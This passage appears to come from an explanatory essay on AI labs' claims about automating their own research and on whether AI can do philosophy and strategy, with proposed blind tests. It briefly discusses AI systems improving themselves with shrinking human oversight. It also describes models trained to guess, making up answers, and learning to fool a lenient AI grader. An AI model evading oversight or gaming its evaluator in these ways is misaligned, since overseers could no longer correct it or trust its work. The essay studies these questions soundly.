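Google DeepMind's figures look much more modest. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and concluded that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work.

According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no speed-up"), Google's own report draws on internal records and a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code. Agents handled 11.9% of code changes entirely in September, up from 7.5% in April, and the rest still needed a person's edits. People were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out what had gone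 wrong in training.

The 88% doesn't measure who sets the direction either. An agent could handle a change entirely even if a person had decided that the program needed it. A change also counts towards the figure whether a person rewrote most of the code or corrected one line.

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research and development work, by level of automation | Claude led 26% in August 2026 |
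| OpenAI | Research tasks that would take a person two to four hours | Agents completed 46% in October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Changes to its code | About 88% needed a person's edits in September 2026 |

These numbers therefore don't show that Anthropic's models lead twice as much work as Google DeepMind's. Each company measured itself, with its own definitions. If an agent wrote a long program from a short request and a person then fixed one line, Anthropic might well count the task as led by AI, while Google DeepMind would put it among the 88%.

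Google DeepMind has since given a more optimistic account. In an interview published on 29 November, its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that models now help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu also said that people would continue to oversee the process. His account is compatible with the October report if AI has helped a great deal without yet producing a measurable speed-up.

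Some specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect the remaining human role to shrink quickly. In interviews for an October report by the firm Gladstone AI, they predicted that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months. A system that improved itself without people would have to choose its own research problems, an ability that these companies' figures don't currently cover. We should know by late 2027 whether the specialists were right about it.

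### Policy and long-range strategy

No published study seems to have asked specialists to rate AI-written policy papers or long-term strategies against those of professionals without knowing who wrote them. This is a serious gap because governments and companies can already use models to draft such documents.

The closest evidence doesn't fill this gap, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion and Payne's study had no blind expert ratings. Any new study would need raters who check the substance, or they could reward polish. The experiment with consultants and GPT-4 already showed this risk.

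The outcome of a 15-year plan comes too late to help anyone judge it. Even much shorter periods are hard for well-informed people to predict. In METR's autumn assessment, its researchers saw no major bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But they had no confidence in that conclusion, and their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times in 11 weeks.

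## Whether skill on checkable questions carries over, and what tests would show it

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, but nothing comparable has happened in philosophy. In a comment on Daily Nous that summer, the philosopher Eric Steinhart said AI was good at combining old ideas and improving old results but seldom produced deep new insights. He acknowledged that a recent proof in graph theory, the mathematics of networks, might mean that AI had reached a higher level in mathematics.

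If the ability behind these proofs carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check, models should become good philosophers and strategists without much special effort. If it doesn't, AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still give poor advice about what is fair or what a government should aim for.

### Why general ability might be enough

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for optimism is that philosophical problems such as Newcomb's problem don't require physical experiments, so progress could be fast once models are good enough. The blogger accepts that this is mostly an argument about speed. Mathematics doesn't require experiments either, but a computer can check a proof, and no program can check a theory of justice.

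A better argument starts from human evolution. People know many things that they can't verify, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old and that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people also know the answers to some hard philosophical puzzles. In Sleeping Beauty, for example, an experimenter puts a woman to sleep and tosses a coin. The experimenter wakes her once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Bentham's Bulldog is confident that when she wakes, the probability that the coin landed heads is one third.

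People can do philosophy because evolution gave them a general ability to reason, not because solving philosophical puzzles helped our ancestors have more children. Companies that train AI to think clearly about important subjects are training for philosophical ability more directly than evolution selected for it.

The argument shows that philosophical ability can appear without direct selection, but it relies on a single case. Human philosophers also get years of criticism from teachers and colleagues, so they don't become good at philosophy through general intelligence alone. And the Sleeping Beauty problem is a questionable example of knowledge, since many philosophers think the answer is one half.

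Differences between people suggest that being good at philosophy takes more than intelligence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, has observed that most people in cryptography are very intelligent and careful but not particularly good philosophers. This is weak evidence, because most cryptographers have never tried to become philosophers.

Bentham's Bulldog considers two further problems. The first is that an AI that feels nothing might not understand why pain is bad. The reply is that models pick up human intuitions from human writing, and current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. These copied intuitions help with familiar cases but may be a poor guide to cases nobody has written about. The second problem is that better reasoning might only make a model's beliefs more consistent, without correcting the moral assumptions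 it started from.

### Why training might leave philosophy behind

Cooper and colleagues note that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify, because current training depends heavily on plentiful data and reliable feedback. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

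This training may even make models worse at open-ended thinking, according to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, a blog essay from August 2026. One worry is overconfidence, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" usually both score zero, which makes guessing the better choice. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. If a wrong answer lost a third of a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 25%.

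The essay's best evidence is that OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Philosophers often need to say that a question is confused or that its answer depends on something, and this kind of reward does little to teach a model to do that.

Another worry is that training narrows the range of ideas a model produces. Suppose a trained model always solves 60% of a set of problems and never solves the others, while an untrained model has a 20% chance on every problem. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves far more. With 20 attempts per problem and a program to pick out the correct ones, the untrained model solves about 99%, while the trained model still solves 60%. Some researchers have found a pattern like this in open-weight models, though others report that longer and better-controlled training expands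 the range of problems a model can solve. In philosophy, the extra variety would help only someone who could recognise the good ideas.

The same training also teaches models to check their steps and sustain a long argument, which philosophers need to do too. To find out whether it helps or harms overall, the essay proposes comparing copies of a model from before and after each kind of training. For example, researchers could ask each copy why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent and see which ones point out that he didn't. Apparently nobody has run this comparison for philosophy.

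Expert judgement can also supply some of the missing feedback. When researchers trained a small Qwen model on a few hundred expert-rated critiques, it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 at judging arguments. A few hundred ratings is very little data for training an AI model, so part of the problem may be that companies have made little effort to collect more.

### Wei Dai and Joe Carlsmith

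Around the start of 2024, image generators could produce convincing landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai argued that AI might be bad at philosophy for some of the same reasons. Good examples of philosophy are scarce and make up a small share of the training data, and a lot of material labelled "philosophy" doesn't help.

Dai expected image generators' trouble with hands to be temporary, because anyone can see when a generated hand has six fingers, and developers can always take more photographs. He later added that the generators had become much better at hands, as he had expected. In philosophy, however, nobody can quickly produce more good work, and it is hard to recognise when a model has improved.

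A commenter asked why models wouldn't learn philosophy from the existing literature and from people rating their answers, and thought people would notice an incompetent AI and refuse to hand decisions to it. Dai was unsure about many of these points but thought the uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. One of Dai's fears is that technology will keep advancing faster than the wisdom needed to use it. Another is that AI companies will make their models persuasive before the models are good at philosophy, so that people come to believe bad arguments. Since Dai wrote this, Hackenburg and colleagues have found that models out-persuade elite debaters in text chats, which makes the second fear more plausible.

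Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, is more optimistic about AI's ability. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he describes much of philosophy as deciding how to extend our concepts to unfamiliar cases. We know that lying to customers is manipulative and that giving them accurate prices isn't. It is much less clear what counts as manipulation when an AI can predict how a person will react to every possible wording of a question. The AI may not even be able to ask the person for guidance, because its choice of words would determine the answer.

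Carlsmith separates *capability*, being able to do philosophy in a way that people would endorse on reflection, from *disposition*, actually doing it that way. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably have the capability by default, so disposition is the bigger problem. He calls this kind of philosophy "human-like" because some questions may have no objectively right answer. If so, reasoning well wouldn't necessarily lead an intelligent system to extend our concepts the way we would.

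Dai and Carlsmith disagree less than they seem to. Carlsmith says the capability will come eventually and that it may matter a great deal whether it comes early, while Dai worries it will come too late. Both think philosophy is unusually hard to evaluate. Carlsmith compares it with long-range forecasting, where researchers can at least grade a forecaster's shorter-term or older predictions. Researchers never get that kind of evidence in philosophy, especially in ethics.

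### What the scores show so far

The best data on this question come from the Conceptual Reasoning Index. If general ability carries over, a company's newer and more capable models should score higher on the index, even though nobody can check the answers to most of its questions. Cooper and colleagues plotted the scores of models that were their company's most capable when released, and found a steady rise.

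But the models that lead on other benchmarks don't always lead on this one. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' top performers on many outside benchmarks in August 2026, but each company had another model that scored higher on the index. This could mean that conceptual reasoning is partly a separate skill. It could also be chance, because small errors in the scores can decide which of two nearly equal models comes first.

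On the whole, the index is evidence that ability carries over, at least for judging arguments. It is little evidence about producing original philosophy, which Dai worries about more.

The evidence on strategy is mixed. In the Kickstarter tournament, scores on hard expert questions predicted foresight much better than coding scores. Several of the more capable models ran the simulated battery company worse than lighter ones. AI has caught up with professional forecasters on short-term questions, where every forecast is eventually scored. Fast progress in forecasting and uneven progress elsewhere is roughly what we'd expect if progress depends heavily on feedback.

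### The AI Philosophy Competition

The AI Philosophy Competition directly tests whether AI can produce good philosophy. Its organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore, invited up to three original essays from each entrant on any philosophical topic. AI had to write most of each essay, but entrants could guide it and had to report how they produced each one. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

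The judges include at least twelve philosophers, among them David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics. The main prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods.

| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Judges think an essay written with little guidance would deserve a place in a good journal | Models can produce good philosophy largely by themselves |
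| The best essays are good, but entrants chose the thesis and corrected the drafts | Models can do what Claude did for Goldstein's article |
| Only essays that rely on logic or probability are good | Ability carries over mainly to the checkable parts of philosophy |
| No essay is good | Models are still weak, or the entrants didn't get the best out of them |

The method reports make this more informative than a journal acceptance, because they should show how much of the thinking the entrants did. They could also help separate capability from disposition. If a model writes a dull essay in response to a plain request but an excellent one through an elaborate procedure, it had the ability but didn't use it by default.

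In *AI Philosophy Competition*, a post on his blog Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter calls the judging panel good but notes that it leans towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where he thinks models might do better. If the judges found AI-assisted formal epistemology (the study of belief using logic and probability) as good as human work, that would be weak evidence about ethics or political philosophy, where an argument depends more on what the author notices about human life.

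Winning won't show that an essay is good, since it may only be the best of a weak set. The judges' comments on the winner's quality will matter more than the ranking. But the judges know that AI wrote most of every entry, and the announced rules don't include any human essays for comparison. Luck also raises winners' scores. If judges' errors vary as much as the essays' true quality does, an essay that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points above average in true quality. Having a few philosophers from outside the panel read the winning essay would help correct for this.

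### Ranking AI ideas among encyclopedia ideas

Jacob Pfau designed an earlier test, which looks at ideas instead of essays, for *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the prediction site Manifold. He planned to recruit three judges who had philosophy degrees or were studying for one. Each would read short summaries of four unfamiliar ideas, three from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and one from an AI system, and rank them by how impressive it would be if a peer had thought of them. The AI would pass with a judge if its idea didn't come last, and it needed to pass with two of the three.

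Pfau also required the AI's idea to be original and barred its prompt from including ideas from the same area of philosophy. Each summary would describe earlier work, so that judges could see what was new. After a commenter pointed out that Pfau could help the AI by picking dull encyclopedia entries, he agreed to have the judges write the encyclopedia summaries for one another.

In December 2025, he posted draft instructions for the judges, and traders put the chance of a pass at 16%. No result seems to be public, so it is unclear whether he ran the test.

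The test would have been easier to pass than its name suggests. Pfau himself warned traders about how noisy the rule was. The table estimates how often an AI would pass, using a standard ranking model related to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Chance that the AI's idea beats a given encyclopedia idea | Chance of passing with one judge | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8% |
| 25% | 42% | 38% |
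| 50% | 75% | 84% |

An AI whose ideas lost to the encyclopedia's three times out of four would still pass more than a third of the time. If there were 30 judges and the AI had to rank in the top two for at least half of them, the test would be much harder to pass by luck.

Pfau would also have chosen the AI's ideas to give it the best chance, so some of the credit for a good one would belong to him. Judges who are new to the subject can tell from a one-page summary whether an idea looks impressive, but they can't easily tell whether it would survive a specialist's objections. Still, the test measures whether a model can have an idea worth writing about, which most of the comparisons so far leave out.

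### Going beyond human graders

These tests rely on people to recognise good philosophy. If models become better philosophers than their graders, we'll need another way to evaluate them. Bentham's Bulldog discusses two proposals.

One approach starts with philosophers grading models on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use those grades to train the models to reason better. The improved models then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. This relies on people often being able to recognise better work than they could produce. Most philosophers couldn't have written Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, but they can see that it is excellent.

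Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that this repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to, according to Forethought's summary of his podcast conversation with Bentham's Bulldog. His doubt has some support, since Claude Opus 4.5 was too lenient when judging counterexamples. A model trained to score well with such a judge could learn to write objections that only look good. Mistakes like this could grow at each step, with no person skilled enough to notice.

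Bentham's Bulldog suggests checking whether separately trained models reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be reassuring if the models were independent, but most learn from much the same text. In the study of European human rights cases, the three model judges agreed closely with one another but only weakly with the human consensus.

Researchers could test the ladder now by starting it with undergraduates, who would grade the first generation of models. Professors who took no part in the training could then check the later generations. If the professors found that the models kept improving well past undergraduate level, we'd have some reason to trust a ladder that started with professors.

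In the other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways. For example, one might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories. Researchers would see which did best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the winners about philosophy.

The best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics. Suppose the AI with the strongest preference for simple theories does best on the checkable questions. In ethics, it might well favour the theory that only pleasure and pain matter, because few theories are simpler. Its success in physics would be evidence that simple theories tend to be true in physics, but we'd still have to ask whether morality is simple. Two AIs could also do equally well on every checkable question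 and give opposite answers about ethics because they started with different intuitions.

Shulman's plan looks better for strategy than for ethics, because the gap between checkable and uncheckable questions is much smaller in strategy. In a 2024 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI could extend expert advice to subjects that people now treat as matters of subjective judgement, including foreign affairs. He thinks progress is possible there because some people already forecast such questions measurably better than others. Whether another government is bluffing has a factual answer, even if nobody learns it for years, so good reasoning about past bluffs should help in judging new ones.

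### A stronger test for each subject

The tests sketched here would cost far more than the existing ones, but researchers could run both with current methods.

| | Philosophy | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a 3,000-word paper on a thesis of the author's own choice, then answer a referee's objection | Advise the owner of a small shop for a year |
| Human group | 50 philosophers who have recently published in leading journals, writing two papers each in their own field | 40 consultants with at least ten years' experience in retail, advising 20 shops each |
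| Blinding | An editor puts every paper and reply into the same format and sends them out after the same delay | Owners get all advice in writing through the same website, after the same delay, and agree beforehand not to know who wrote it |
| Selection rule | Researchers fix the model and its instructions in advance, and nobody picks among its papers | Researchers assign shops at random and count every one, including those that close |
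| Pass mark | Specialists prefer the AI's paper in at least 45 of 100 pairs matched by field | Researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, that profits grew five or more percentage points less with AI advice |

In the philosophy test, three specialists would read each pair of papers and decide by majority. A model as good as the philosophers would reach 45 wins about 86% of the time, while one with a 35% chance of winning each pair would do so about 2% of the time. The test would let authors choose the thesis, since most existing tests give the model a problem. It would also include a reply to an objection, since raters in Meng and colleagues' study complained that models couldn't defend their arguments.

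The referees should also read some papers by undergraduates. If they didn't clearly prefer the professionals' papers, a tie between the professionals and the AI would mean little. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, lay judges rated philosophers no higher than other lay people, and a similar result here would make the test useless. A second panel could read the papers a year later and judge which arguments had survived criticism.

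The strategy test needs a similar check. Another 800 shops should get no advice, and the AI would have to beat this group too, because AI and consultants could easily do equally well if neither had any effect. If profit growth varied between shops with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, comparing two groups of 800 would give a margin of error of about three points. An AI adviser exactly as good as the consultants would then meet the main pass mark about nine times in ten.

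Unlike most of the simulations, this test would include real rivals who can respond. If one shop cuts its prices, the shop across the road may do the same. A year is also long enough for some bad ideas to fail. But shopkeepers make many small decisions, while a government choosing an alliance makes a single decision that nobody can assign at random. For choices like that, the best evidence we can get is probably blind expert ratings of written plans, together with forecasts of each plan's results.
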